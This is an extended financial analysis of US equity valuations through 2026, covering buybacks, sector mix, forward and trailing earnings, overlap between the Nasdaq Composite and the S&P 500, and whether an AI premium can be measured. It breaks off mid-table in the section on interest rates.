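The shift from dividends to buybacks explains essentially none of the rise in the S&P 500's price-dividend ratio since 2015, because companies made that shift before 2014. Dividends have since stayed near 39% of total payout, with some variation from year to year. Between the end of 2014 and the end of 2024, the price-dividend ratio rose by 54% and the ratio of price to total payout rose by 55%.

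Counting buybacks as well as dividends changes the comparison with the dot-com boom. At the end of 2001, when the S&P 500 had already fallen 22% in two years, it still cost 38 times total payout (dividends plus buybacks). According to S&P Dow Jones Indices (2025), the index was worth $57.0 trillion in September 2025 and total payout over the previous year was a record $1.685 trillion, a ratio of 34. The index in 2025 was therefore close to its dot-com record on dividends but cheaper than at the end of 2001 on total payout. This comparison is a bit generous to 2025, because profits fell by almost a third in 2001 and companies may have held back on buybacks.

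The table above stops at 2024 because the NYU Stern entry for 2025 looks wrong. It puts dividends and buybacks at 120 points, down from 188, a fall of more than a third in a year when S&P reported a record total. That entry would give a ratio of 57 and could suggest that buybacks had collapsed.

Total payout also has a weakness, because the usual figures count the shares that companies buy back but not the new shares they issue, for example to staff. A 1% US tax on buybacks, charged after subtracting new shares, gives an estimate of the effect. S&P Dow Jones Indices put the tax for S&P 500 companies at $2.25 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which implies net buybacks of about $225 billion. That is about 10% less than the headline figure of $249 billion, so subtracting new shares doesn't change total payout much.

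### Has AI spending cut buybacks?

Some of the largest companies have cut buybacks sharply to pay for data centres, but total buybacks have kept growing. S&P 500 companies spent $1.020 trillion on buybacks in the year to September 2025, up 11%, even though Alphabet and Meta were already spending less on them than the year before. Nvidia, which sells chips to both companies, raised its buybacks from $34.5 billion to $51.8 billion.

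Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $13.6 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, down from $81.8 billion in the same months of 2025, according to *微软等五家科技巨头的AI支出激增挤压回购* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares, after buying back $66.5 billion of them a year earlier. The five companies spent 9.3% of their operating cash on dividends and buybacks, down from 27.4%.

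Increases at other companies more than offset these cuts. The research firm Birinyi Associates counted $825.4 billion of S&P 500 buybacks in the first three quarters of 2026, 15% more than a year earlier and a record for the period, according to figures in 金融界's *AI投资热潮未阻美股回购步伐* (2026). Banks and energy companies bought back more, and the technology sector spent 37.5% more than a year earlier. S&P puts Alphabet and Meta in communication services, so the technology figure excludes their cuts. Goldman Sachs found that buybacks grew 15% in the first half of the year and 20% in the second quarter, according to 张's *企业回购重启，华尔街最大买家即将按下买入键？* (2026). Worldwide, technology companies overtook financial companies as the largest source of buybacks in the second quarter, as reported in Investment Week's *Global share buybacks jump 26.8% to $572bn as technology overtakes financials* (2026).

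These growth rates are reliable only when the figures for both years come from the same source. Birinyi's figures imply about $718 billion for the first three quarters of 2025, while S&P's quarterly totals for the same months add up to $777 billion. Comparing Birinyi's 2026 figure with S&P's 2025 figure would give growth of 6% instead of 15%.

A price-dividend ratio reflects none of this. The five companies' dividends rose from $33.9 billion to $37.0 billion in the same nine months, while their total payout fell by 56%. The index's total payout probably grew by about 12% over the year to September 2026 while its price rose by about 15%, which would put the ratio of price to total payout at roughly 35.

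The effect on future growth could be larger. Alphabet cut its share count by 9.5% between the end of 2020 and 2025, which the bank ING estimates added about 2% a year to its earnings per share before any growth in profit. Alphabet has now given up that boost, at least for a while. Bank of America expects net buybacks to add half a percentage point to S&P 500 earnings per share in 2027, compared with about one point in most past years. It also notes that the large cloud companies now issue more shares than they buy back.

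In the Gordon model, a dividend yield of 1.06% is the gap between the return investors require and the growth they expect. If growth were permanently half a percentage point lower and nothing else changed, the gap would widen to 1.56% and the price-dividend ratio would drop from 94 to 64. But the companies cut buybacks to build data centres. If the data centres earn more than shareholders could have earned with the cash, growth will rise and the ratio may be justified. If they earn less, shareholders would have been better off with the buybacks. The ratio depends on what investors believe about these returns, and nobody will know for some years whether they are right.

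### The mix of companies in the index

The index's ratio can also rise when no company's ratio does. Suppose a market has two groups of shares. One trades at 40 times dividends and makes up 80% of the market's value, and the other trades at 200 times dividends and makes up 20%. The first group yields 2.5% and the second 0.5%, so the whole market yields 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 2.1%, which is a price-dividend ratio of 47.6.

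Suppose the second group's dividends and share prices both grow much faster than the first group's, until the weights are 65% and 35%. The market's yield is then 0.65 × 2.5% + 0.35 × 0.5% = 1.8%, and its price-dividend ratio is 55.6. The ratio has risen by 17%, although each share still costs the same multiple of its dividends.

Real sectors differ by about as much as the invented groups. S&P Dow Jones Indices gave these dividend yields for the third quarter of 2025:

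| Sector of the S&P 500 | Dividend yield | Price-dividend ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information technology | 0.53% | 189 |
| Consumer discretionary (includes Amazon and Tesla) | 0.63% | 159 |
| Communication services (includes Alphabet and Meta) | 0.87% | 115 |
| Financials | 1.42% | 70 |
| Consumer staples | 2.56% | 39 |
| Energy | 3.43% | 29 |
| Whole index | 1.19% | 84 |

The technology sector's price-dividend ratio is high partly because its companies prefer buybacks to dividends. Nvidia paid dividends at a rate of under $1 billion a year, about a fiftieth of what it spent on its own shares. Counting buybacks narrows the gap between the sector and the whole index but does not close it, with payout yields of 1.94% and 2.99% respectively.

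The S&P 500's price-dividend ratio rose from 51 in January 2015 to 84 in September 2025. By a rough calculation, technology's growing weight in the index could account for about 10 of those 33 points. S&P's figures imply that technology made up about 35% of the index's value in September 2025, and that the other ten sectors together yielded about 1.55%. At the start of 2015, technology made up about a fifth of the index. With that weight and 2025 sector yields, the index would have yielded 1.35%, a ratio of 74 instead of 84.

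That estimate is only a guide. Technology's weight grew partly because investors came to pay higher multiples for technology shares, so some of the 10 points reflect revaluation. But S&P moved Alphabet and Facebook (now Meta) out of the technology sector in 2018, which makes the sector's growth look smaller than it was.

The same arithmetic means that the ratio of a broad index can't show the valuation gap between two groups inside it. In the invented market, weights of 65% and 35% and multiples of 40 and 200 give an index ratio of 55.6. With the same weights, multiples of 50 and 70 give the same ratio, and so does a market in which every share trades at 55.6 times dividends. A record ratio for the S&P 500 is therefore compatible with a wide AI premium, a small one, or none.

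### A dividend series for the Nasdaq

Comparing the two indices on dividends requires a series for the Nasdaq Composite like the one Shiller built for the S&P 500. One can work it out from the two versions of the index, since the total return version differs from the price version only by dividends. For each month,

dividends = last month's price level × (total return − price gain)

If the Composite starts a month at 20,000, gains 2.00% in price and returns 2.05% with dividends, its companies paid dividends worth 0.05% of 20,000, or 10 points. Dividing the latest price by the sum of twelve months' dividends gives a price-dividend ratio. It is best to calculate the returns from index levels, because published returns rounded to two decimal places could be off by a combined 0.01 of a percentage point, a fifth of the month's dividend in this example.

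Annual figures give a quick estimate of about 154 for the Composite's price-dividend ratio in 2025, based on the dividend yield of about 0.65% derived earlier from its price gain and total return. The true ratio was higher, perhaps around 170, because the total return includes gains on dividends reinvested while prices rose, which inflates the yield. Monthly data largely removes this error.

Either figure is close to twice the S&P 500's ratio of 87 on the same date. It is unclear how much of the difference reflects valuation, because payout policy and company mix also affect the ratios, as described above. Amazon, which made up 5.6% of the Composite in June 2026, pays no dividend, so it adds to the index's price but not to its dividends, whether its shares are cheap or expensive.

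## Does the Nasdaq's lead measure a valuation gap between AI and other shares?

According to the caption of Chen's chart, a rising ratio of the Nasdaq Composite to the S&P 500 "indicates growing relative valuations". That would be true if earnings in the two indices had grown at the same rate, but they haven't. By late 2026 the large Nasdaq companies traded at about the same multiple of forecast earnings as the S&P 500. On that measure, faster earnings growth explains all of the Composite's 44% lead since the end of 2014. If past earnings are used instead, higher valuations probably explain some of the lead.

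The ratio is also a poor measure of AI valuations, because the two indices share most of their largest companies. When investors pay more for AI shares, both indices rise, and the ratio moves by perhaps a fifth of the underlying change.

### Splitting the lead into earnings and multiples

On a logarithmic scale, the relative price ratio splits into an earnings part and a multiple part that add up:

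log change in relative price ratio = log change in relative earnings + log change in relative multiples

The Nasdaq Composite's level relative to the S&P 500's is the product of its relative earnings and its relative multiple. Relative earnings are the Composite's earnings in index points divided by the S&P 500's, and the relative multiple is the Composite's price-earnings ratio divided by the S&P 500's. From the end of 2014 to 4 December 2026, the Composite's relative level rose by a factor of 1.44, or 0.36 in logs. Splitting that rise between earnings and multiples requires both indices' price-earnings ratios at both dates.

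Data vendors publish price-earnings ratios for the Nasdaq-100 far more widely than for the Composite, so this section uses the Nasdaq-100. The Nasdaq-100 leaves out banks and thousands of smaller companies, many of which lose money, so the Composite's ratio is probably higher.

It is fairly clear that the Nasdaq-100 ended the period with little or no valuation premium over the S&P 500. Prior reported in *QQQ (NASDAQ: QQQ) Hits Lowest Forward Valuation Since 2016* (2026) that the largest fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 traded at 17.5 times forward earnings, its lowest multiple since 2016. The S&P 500 stood at 17.7 on 5 November, according to the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026). The two figures may come from different dates. If Prior's is from the market's low on 20 November, when the S&P 500 was also cheaper, the Nasdaq-100 carried a premium of about 5%.

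The evidence for the Nasdaq-100's premium over the S&P 500 in early 2015 is indirect. The S&P 500's forward ratio averaged 17.6 over the past fifteen years and 19.1 over the past ten, which implies an average of about 14.6 for the five years to November 2016. The Nasdaq-100 traded at about 17.5 or less at some point in 2016. These figures suggest a premium of up to about a fifth in those years, and possibly much less. The table shows how the split depends on this starting premium.

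| Nasdaq-100's premium over the S&P 500 in early 2015 | Forward basis, to December 2026: relative multiples | Forward basis: relative earnings | Trailing basis, to end of 2025: relative multiples | Trailing basis: relative earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | +44% | +26% | +17% |
| 10% | −9% | +58% | +15% | +29% |
| 20% | −17% | +73% | +5% | +40% |
| 30% | −23% | +87% | −3% | +52% |

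Multiplying the two changes in each row gives the Composite's lead, which was 48% at the end of 2025 and 44% in December 2026. The forward columns treat the two indices' multiples as equal in late 2026. If the Nasdaq-100 instead had a 5% premium, about five points would shift from earnings to multiples in each row.

On the forward basis, multiples contributed little or nothing to the lead for any starting premium in the table. On the trailing basis, they contributed between an eighth and three-fifths of the lead, measured in logarithms, if the starting premium was between zero and 20%. Better data for 2015 would narrow that range.

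The trailing columns use a ratio of 32 for the Nasdaq-100 and 25 for the S&P 500. The S&P 500 figure comes from the NYU Stern table. The Nasdaq-100 figure comes from The Daily Upside's *Overenthusiastic or Just Right?* (2025), which calls it a forward ratio, but it is probably mislabelled because it matches the index's trailing ratio at that time.

### Why forward and trailing earnings disagree

A forward ratio equals the trailing ratio divided by one plus expected earnings growth. Suppose one company trades at 30 times past earnings and another at 20, a gap of 50%. If analysts expect earnings to grow by 50% at the first and 5% at the second, their forward ratios are 20 and about 19, so the gap at the same prices is only about 5%.

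Expected growth was very high in 2026. Forecast earnings for the S&P 500 rose 34% between the start of the year and 5 November while the index rose 7%, so its forward price-to-earnings ratio fell by about a fifth. In September, Yardeni's *Tech Is Top Dog Again As Investors Conclude It Is Cheap* (2026) described analysts raising their forecasts faster than prices rose. His firm's November note, *US MARKETS CALL* (2026), called the market "an earnings-led bull market" the same week technology shares plunged.

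Some of this growth has already happened. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter ending in July, up 117% from a year earlier, and Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled to $16.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Trades at Valuation Discount* (2026). Once a quarter like that is included in the past twelve months, it lowers the trailing ratio as well. A trailing split calculated at the end of 2026 would therefore probably attribute more of the lead to earnings than the 2025 split does.

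### The technology sector from October 2025 to November 2026

The past year provides the clearest case against reading the price ratio as a valuation gap, because the S&P 500's technology sector has usable forward price-to-earnings ratios for the start and end of that period. The sector's ratio peaked at 32 in October 2025, as 樊 reported in *芯片股五周跌30%，科技板块估值腰斩，华尔街怎么看？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. By 5 November 2026 it was 17.1, against 17.9 for the whole index, according to Reuters figures cited by EconoTimes. This was the sector's first discount to the index since 2017.

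The multiple on the rest of the index can be calculated from these ratios and the sector's weight. A sector's share of the index's earnings is its share of the index's value times the index's multiple, divided by the sector's multiple. In October 2025, technology made up 35% of the S&P 500 and the index traded at 22.2 times forward earnings, according to Buchbinder's *Fiber Optics vs. Data Centers*. In late 2026, the sector's weight was about 37%.

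| S&P 500 | October 2025 | 5 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology's share of value | 35% | 37% |
| Technology's share of forecast earnings | 24% | 39% |
| Technology's forward ratio | 32 | 17.1 |
| Other sectors' forward ratio | 19 | 18.4 |
| Technology's premium over other sectors | +68% | −7% |

The October 2025 column combines a figure for 7 October with the sector's high for the month, so the 68% premium is slightly too large. If the whole index's multiple was 23 when the sector peaked, the premium was about 60%. Either way, a large valuation gap disappeared in thirteen months, while the multiple on the other sectors hardly changed. The price ratio of the Composite to the S&P 500 was 3.40 at the end of 2025 and 3.31 on 4 December 2026.

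The valuation gap closed because technology companies' forecast earnings caught up with their prices, so Chen's chart shows almost no change over that period. The Irish Times' *Big tech is getting bigger, but its valuations are shrinking* (2026) described the same pattern in August. Earnings at the largest technology companies had grown faster than their share prices, while other S&P 500 shares had become more expensive.

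### How much depends on the forecasts

This analysis takes analysts' forecasts as given, but those forecasts changed very quickly. Truist Wealth strategists Keith Lerner and Jake Reid wrote on 30 October that analysts had raised their technology profit forecasts by about 17% in three months. They also called the earnings estimates "the key risk".

One reason for doubt is that AI companies finance each other. A chip maker or cloud company invests in an AI developer, and the developer promises to buy chips or computing from it. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), a summary of the International Monetary Fund's latest financial stability report, counts 14 such deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised revenue. If a developer at the centre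 of these deals ran short of money, its suppliers would lose forecast revenue, and their investments in the developer would lose value at the same time.

The valuation gap would reappear if technology companies' earnings fell far enough below forecasts. Suppose the other sectors earn what analysts expect and trade at 18.4 times those earnings. If technology companies earned 20% less than forecast, a buyer at November's prices would have paid 21.4 times earnings, a premium of 16%. A premium as large as October 2025's would require earnings 45% below forecast. That would be an enormous miss for a whole sector, although a similar one followed the dot-com boom.

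A lower forward ratio can also mean that investors doubt the forecasts. If they expect technology earnings to come in 20% below what analysts have published, then the ratio of 17.1 is equivalent to about 21 times the earnings they expect. The published ratio alone can't distinguish a cheap sector from one whose forecasts investors doubt. Trailing earnings have less of this problem, though they can also be unusually high for a while.

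### March 2000 as a test

The dot-com peak is a good test because the ratio of the Nasdaq Composite to the S&P 500 was about as high then as it has been recently. On 10 March 2000, the Composite closed at 5,049 and the S&P 500 at 1,395, a ratio of 3.62. On 6 October 2026, when both indices set records, the ratio was 3.53. If the ratio measured a valuation gap, the gap should have been about the same on both dates.

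The valuation gap between the Nasdaq-100 and the S&P 500 was far larger in 2000, when the Nasdaq-100 traded at 60 times forward earnings, according to The Daily Upside, and the S&P 500 at about 25, according to Buchbinder.

| Date | Composite / S&P 500 | Nasdaq-100 forward ratio | S&P 500 forward ratio | Nasdaq-100 multiple / S&P 500 multiple | Relative earnings, March 2000 = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
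| March 2000 | 3.62 | 60 | 25 | 2.4 | 100 |
| Autumn 2025 | 3.40 | at most 32 | 22.2 | at most 1.44 | at least 156 |
| Late 2026 | 3.31 | 17.5 | 17.7 | 1.0 | about 220 |

(The autumn 2025 row uses the price ratio from the end of that year. Its 32 is an upper limit because the forward ratio would have been lower if the figure is really a trailing one.)

The last column divides the price ratio by the relative multiple, using the Nasdaq-100's multiple for the Composite. The price ratio was nearly the same in 2026 as in March 2000, but Nasdaq earnings were more than twice as large relative to the S&P 500's. In March 2000, the ratio would have been 1.5 if Nasdaq companies had traded at the S&P 500's multiple. The actual ratio was 1.43 when both indices reached their lows on 9 October 2002. Earnings had changed a great deal in between, so the close match is partly luck, but the valuation gap disappeared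 through falling prices, whereas in 2026 it disappeared mostly through rising earnings forecasts.

Estimates for the whole market show a similar contrast. The National (2025) reported that in October 2025 Tobias Adrian, who runs the IMF's monetary and capital markets department, put shares at about 10% overvalued, compared with 20% in 1999. He pointed out that the companies behind the AI boom were already making large profits.

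Differences in profits could also undermine the comparison with 2000. In October 2025 the S&P 500's price-to-sales ratio was at a record, well above its late-1990s level, and its price-to-book ratio (price relative to the net assets recorded in companies' accounts) was above its dot-com high. Buchbinder attributed this to companies earning more from each dollar of sales and needing fewer physical assets. If profit margins stay high, earnings are the better yardstick, and by that measure shares were cheaper than in 2000. If competition or the cost of data centres lowers margins, the price-to-sales comparison becomes more worrying. The argument about assets is weaker for companies that spend heavily on data centres, because they need many more physical assets than they did a few years ago.

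### Companies that both indices hold

Even a perfect adjustment for earnings would leave the second problem, which is that the Composite and the S&P 500 share many of the same companies. The Composite's largest holdings are in nine companies. All of them except SpaceX are also in the S&P 500, and those eight made up 50.5% of the Composite's value on 30 June 2026. Smaller companies in both indices, such as Meta and Costco, raise the overlap well above half.

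Technology makes up 63.5% of the Nasdaq Composite by Nasdaq's classification. It also makes up about 37% of the S&P 500, according to Prior, even though S&P Dow Jones Indices uses a narrower definition that leaves out Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Technology's share of the S&P 500 was about 33% at the end of February 2000.

Neither index separates AI shares from other shares well. The Composite includes Costco, PepsiCo and the drug maker Amgen, whose shares count in the numerator of the ratio whatever happens to AI. Oracle, which rents out computing to AI developers, and Dell trade on the New York Stock Exchange. Both are in the S&P 500 but not the Composite, so the ratio falls when good AI news lifts their shares. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes Nvidia's chips, is in neither index.

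### How much the overlap dilutes the signal

Suppose AI shares make up 60% of the Composite and 40% of the S&P 500, and that the remaining shares perform equally well in both. Call the logarithmic gain of AI shares *a* and that of other shares *b*. Then, approximately,

log change in Composite = 0.6*a* + 0.4*b*

log change in S&P 500 = 0.4*a* + 0.6*b*

log change in ratio = 0.2 (*a* − *b*)

The logarithm of the ratio moves by a fifth of the true gap between AI and other shares. If the ratio rises by 10%, its logarithm rises by 0.095, so the true gap is five times that, or 0.477. This means AI shares gained about 61% relative to the rest.

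The answer is sensitive to the weights, which depend on the definition of an AI company:

| AI weight in the Composite | AI weight in the S&P 500 | Part of the true log gap that reaches the ratio | Gain of AI shares over others implied by a 10% rise in the ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 40% | 25% | 46% |
| 60% | 40% | 20% | 61% |
| 60% | 45% | 15% | 89% |
| 38% | 28% | 10% | 159% |

The last row uses a narrow definition. Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Broadcom and Micron made up 38% of the Composite at the end of June. Their 28% share of the S&P 500 is an assumption.

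The arithmetic gives a plausible result for the autumn of 2026. Between 6 October and 4 December the ratio fell by about 6%. With weights of 60% and 40%, that implies AI shares lost about 27% relative to other shares. An index of chip makers fell by nearly 30% over five weeks to early November, as 樊 reported, while the average S&P 500 company was doing well. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and chip makers are only part of the AI group.

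The formula does not work over a decade because it assumes that the weights stay at 60% and 40%. If they had, the 44% lead since 2014 would mean that AI shares had gained more than sixfold on the rest. If the weights start at 60% and 40% and then drift with prices, AI shares would need a nineteenfold gain to produce the same lead. In that case the ratio can never rise by more than 50%, because both indices would eventually consist almost entirely of AI shares. Neither version describes what happened, since the weights were much lower in 2014 and companies joined and left the indices. The dilution arithmetic is useful over a few months, but no single factor can convert a long-run change in the ratio into a gain for AI shares.

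The assumption that other shares do equally well in both indices can also be wrong. If AI shares and the Composite's other shares stay flat while the S&P 500's other shares fall 5%, the S&P 500 drops 3% and the ratio rises 3.1%. Anyone using the formula would conclude that AI shares had gained 16% on the rest, though their prices had not changed and they had gained at most about 5% against any other group.

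Something like this may have happened in the late summer of 2026. Marketplace's *As AI soars, other companies show signs of struggle* (2026) reports that companies tied to housing and consumer spending struggled after the Federal Reserve's chairman, Kevin Warsh, signalled higher interest rates in August. By early October, the homebuilder Lennar was down 27% for the year and Tyson Foods was down 11%. Both are in the S&P 500 but trade on the New York Stock Exchange, so their losses raised the ratio without any change in views about AI.

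### New members, transfers and SpaceX

The membership of both indices changes too. Nasdaq's divisor prevents a new member from moving the Composite's level on the day it joins, but the new member does change the split between earnings and multiples. Return to the index from the first section, with members worth $1,000 billion, a divisor of 10 billion and a level of 100. Suppose the members earn $50 billion, so that the index trades at 20 times earnings. A company worth $100 billion that earns only $1 billion now joins:

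| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total value | $1,000 billion | $1,100 billion |
| Total earnings | $50 billion | $51 billion |
| Divisor | 10 billion | 11 billion |
| Index level | 100 | 100 |
| Earnings per index point | 5.00 | 4.64 |
| Price-earnings ratio | 20.0 | 21.6 |

The multiple has risen by 8% and earnings per index point have fallen by 7%, although nobody has changed their mind about the value of any share. An analyst comparing the index before and after would mistake this change for a revaluation.

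This matters more in 2026 because the newly listed companies are so large. SpaceX made up 2.76% of the Composite at the end of June. If it had no earnings, its presence would raise the Composite's price-earnings ratio by 2.8% and leave the S&P 500's unchanged. Anthropic's arrival in November has a similar effect. SpaceX is also hard to classify, because it earns its money mainly from rockets and satellite internet but also develops AI models. Its presence raises the Composite's AI weight by nearly three percentage points only if it is counted as an AI company. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) devotes a special feature to the risks from large flotations and index-tracking investors.

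Established companies also move between the exchanges. Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software, transferred from the New York Stock Exchange to Nasdaq in November 2024, and Walmart did the same in December 2025. Both were already in the S&P 500. Palantir's move slightly increased the weight of AI companies in the Composite, and Walmart's slightly reduced it. Palantir's share gains before the move, including most of its 2024 rise, never counted in the Composite.

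The S&P 500's committee can create larger distortions by waiting to add a company. Tesla's shares rose more than eightfold in 2020, but the S&P 500 did not add it until 21 December, while the Composite held it all year. By a rough estimate, Tesla made up about half a percent of the Composite at the start of the year, so it added about four percentage points to the index's 44% gain. That would explain about three points of the 24% rise in the relative price ratio in 2020, the largest in any year since 2015.

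### Narrower comparisons

Groups that overlap less show the valuation gap better, though each has flaws. The figures below are all forward price-earnings ratios.

| Group | Date | Group's ratio | S&P 500's ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven largest technology companies, held in equal amounts | September 2025 | about 35 | about 22 |
| Ten leading technology companies, median | October 2025 | about 32 | 22.2 |
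| S&P 500 technology sector | October 2025 high | 32 | 22 to 23 |
| S&P 500 technology sector | 5 November 2026 | 17.1 | 17.9 |
| Nasdaq-100 | Late 2026 | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Investors often compare the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. The ratio of 35 in the table, from The Daily Upside, is for a fund that holds the seven in roughly equal amounts. If the seven made up about a third of the S&P 500's value at that multiple, the other 493 traded at about 19 times forward earnings, a gap of more than 80%. The gap between the seven and the whole index is much smaller because the index includes the seven.

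Tesla exaggerates the gap, however, because its earnings were tiny compared with its market value and an equal-weighted fund holds a seventh of its money in Tesla. Without Tesla, the group's ratio would fall from 35 to about 30. The group also includes Apple, which spends far less on AI than the others, and leaves out Broadcom and Micron.

The ten leading technology companies had a median multiple 45% above the S&P 500's in October 2025, according to Evercore ISI figures that Buchbinder cites. In the dot-com era, the leading ten traded at nearly double the index's multiple. A median is less sensitive to one extreme company, but it weights the tenth-largest company the same as Nvidia.

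Equal-weighted indices limit the influence of the largest AI companies by giving every company the same weight, which is about 0.2% in the equal-weighted S&P 500. That index set a record on 4 November 2026 and ended the week within about 1% of where it had started, while the ordinary S&P 500 and the Nasdaq each fell by about 3%, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press. The sell-off that week was concentrated in AI shares, and Thursday was the technology sector's worst day since 2020. Yet the ratio of the Nasdaq to the S&P 500 hardly moved, because both indices fell by about the same amount.

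The equal-weighted comparison is weak because it measures size as much as AI. If the fifty largest companies outperform for reasons unrelated to AI, the ordinary index still pulls ahead of the equal-weighted one. The number of shares at new highs has the same weakness. Marketplace reported that when the S&P 500 set its record on 6 October, only 24 of its members reached their own highs for the year. That figure shows how few companies were leading the market, but it doesn't measure what investors paid for their earnings.

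Comparing chip makers with software companies would be narrower still, since both belong to technology and a change in the multiples of technology shares should affect both. Prices alone are again not enough, because the chip index's fall of nearly 30% could have come from lower earnings forecasts or lower multiples. 樊 reported that Citi's strategists found forecasts for 2027 had stayed stable during the sell-off. This points to lower multiples, although the strategists were describing the stock market as a whole.

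### What central banks and the IMF reported in late 2026

Official reports from the autumn of 2026 mostly agree that earnings had caught up with prices, but differ slightly on how reassuring that is. The Federal Reserve's spring *Financial Stability Report* (2026) put the S&P 500's price-earnings ratio in the upper part of its historical range. According to Yicai's summary of the Fed's autumn report, by November the forward ratio had fallen over the past year because expected earnings had risen, but it was still above its historical median. The extra return investors could expect for holding shares instead of government bonds was still near the low end of its range.

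That judgment depends on the comparison period. In early November, the S&P 500's forward ratio was 17.7, below its ten-year average of 19.1 and almost equal to its fifteen-year average of 17.6. The Fed's longer history includes decades in which shares were cheaper, so a ratio below the ten-year average can still be above the Fed's median.

The IMF said in its October report that the profits of companies at the core of the AI industry had eased the pressure on valuations, according to 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026). It warned that weaker or shorter-lived profits could set off a fall in AI-related prices, and that borrowing and concentration would make the fall worse. A year earlier the fund had been more worried about valuations themselves, which it called "stretched", The Irish Times reported in *Stock market 'concentration risk' now higher than dot-com bubble period,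 IMF warns* (2025).

The European Central Bank put more weight on the earnings forecasts. Its November review said that current valuations depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI companies and that circular financing made the real demand for their products hard to judge. It also warned of "extreme market concentration" in US technology and AI companies, as quoted in Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). If the bank is right about the forecasts, the forward ratios of late 2026 understate the valuation gap, and the trailing ratios are a safer guide until companies report those earnings.

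## Can an AI premium be told apart from a general revaluation of technology shares?

The caption of Chen's chart describes the Nasdaq Composite as heavy in "AI and technology firms", which groups the two together. An AI premium and a technology revaluation would both raise these firms' multiples, so the chart cannot be used to distinguish them.

Research on individual companies is better at separating an AI premium from a general revaluation of technology shares. It shows that news about AI moves the shares of companies in the same industry by different amounts, and in the summer of 2026 the shares of chip makers and software companies moved sharply in opposite directions. A general revaluation would explain neither. But these are price changes over days, weeks or months, and they don't measure how much of the Nasdaq's valuation on a given date was due to AI.

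### One gap, several possible causes

Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet are large, profitable, fast-growing and exposed to AI. Investors also expect much of their profit to come many years ahead, which makes the shares sensitive to interest rates. If investors pay something for each of these traits, then roughly

change in log valuation gap = sum over traits of (difference between the indices in the trait) × (change in what investors pay for it)

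An index comparison gives one number for the left side of the equation, but the right side has at least five unknowns. Suppose the Composite's companies score 0.4 higher than the S&P 500's on scales of both expected growth and AI exposure, and the gap widens by 0.08. Investors could have produced exactly that change by raising what they pay for growth by 0.2, what they pay for AI exposure by 0.2, or what they pay for each by 0.1.

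Data on individual companies help if some grow fast without AI exposure, such as a drug maker with no AI business, or have AI exposure but grow slowly, such as an electricity company that supplies data centres. Few companies fit either description. If the correlation between growth and AI exposure across companies is 0.9, a study needs about five times as many companies to estimate the AI premium as precisely as it could if the two were unrelated.

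One could instead value each company with a model and call the unexplained part of the price a premium. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Zen Chen (2026) define this residual as the logarithm of the price minus the logarithm of the model's value. They warn that a high residual may only mean that the model omits something, such as growth options. In the Gordon model, a share priced at 40 times next year's dividend looks 20% too expensive to an analyst who requires an 8% return and expects 5% dividend growth, but fairly priced if the analyst expects 5.5%.

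### Before and after ChatGPT

The simplest method is to pick the date on which investors started to care about AI, usually the release of ChatGPT, and compare the periods before and after it. The ratio of the Composite to the S&P 500 rose by 2.1% a year in the eight years to the end of 2022 and by 7.6% a year in the next three.

The rise in AI-heavy indices' valuations after November 2022 looks like an AI effect, but some of it may be a rebound from 2022. A simple before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in the period, such as the end of the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises in July 2023. The S&P 500 is a poor control group because it holds most of the same AI companies.

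The result also depends on the starting date. In December 2022, the first month after the release, the Composite lost 8.7% and the S&P 500 lost 5.9%, so the ratio fell by 3%. Another reasonable starting point is 24 May 2023, when Nvidia forecast far higher sales than analysts expected and its shares rose 24% the next day. The ratio had already risen from 2.73 at the end of 2022 to 3.03 at the close that day, before the forecast. About half of the rise from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025 therefore counts as an AI effect only if the starting point is the release.

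A before-and-after comparison of companies instead of indices needs a list of AI companies for the years before 2022, which is hard to draw up. Nvidia was mostly a games business in 2015. In the year to January 2016, it earned more than half of its revenue from graphics chips for games and about 7% from data centres. IBM advertised its Watson system as AI throughout the 2010s and would have been on almost any list in 2015, but its shares were lower at the end of 2020 than at the end of 2014.

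A list of AI companies drawn up today is biased by hindsight. It includes the companies that AI made valuable and leaves out those that spent heavily on AI without success, so its members will appear to have earned a premium all along.

Before 2022, companies mostly used AI for prediction, such as guessing which advertisement a person would click on. Measures built for that period may not identify the companies that gain from newer systems that write text and code.

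### Interest rates

A fall in interest rates raises the value of all shares, but especially those whose profits lie far in the future. Suppose investors require an 8% return on two hypothetical companies, one with dividends growing by 3% a year and the other by 6%. Under the Gordon model, they are worth 20 and 50 times next year's dividend. If the required return drops to 7.5%, the multiples rise to 22.2 and 66.7. The faster-growing company's multiple goes from 2.5 to 3 times that of the slower one, although nothing has changed at either business.

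An explanation based on bond yields fits the years up to 2022 well. The Composite pulled far ahead in 2020, when the ten-year US Treasury yield dropped below 1%, and fell behind in 2022, when the yield rose by more than two percentage points. A straight line fitted to the eight years from 2015 to 2022 has the ratio rising by about 5% in a year when yields don't change, and by about 10 percentage points less for each percentage point that yields rise. The correlation between yearly changes in the ratio and in yields is −0.9. But eight observations is very few, and without 2020 and 2022 the correlation is −0.6.

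| Year | Ten-year yield at year-end | Change in yield (points) | Change in Composite / S&P 500 ratio | Change implied by the 2015–2022 pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 1.9% | −0.8 | +4.9% | +13% |
| 2020 | 0.9% | −1.0 | +23.6% | +15% |
| 2021 | 1.5% | +0.6 | −4.3% | −1% |
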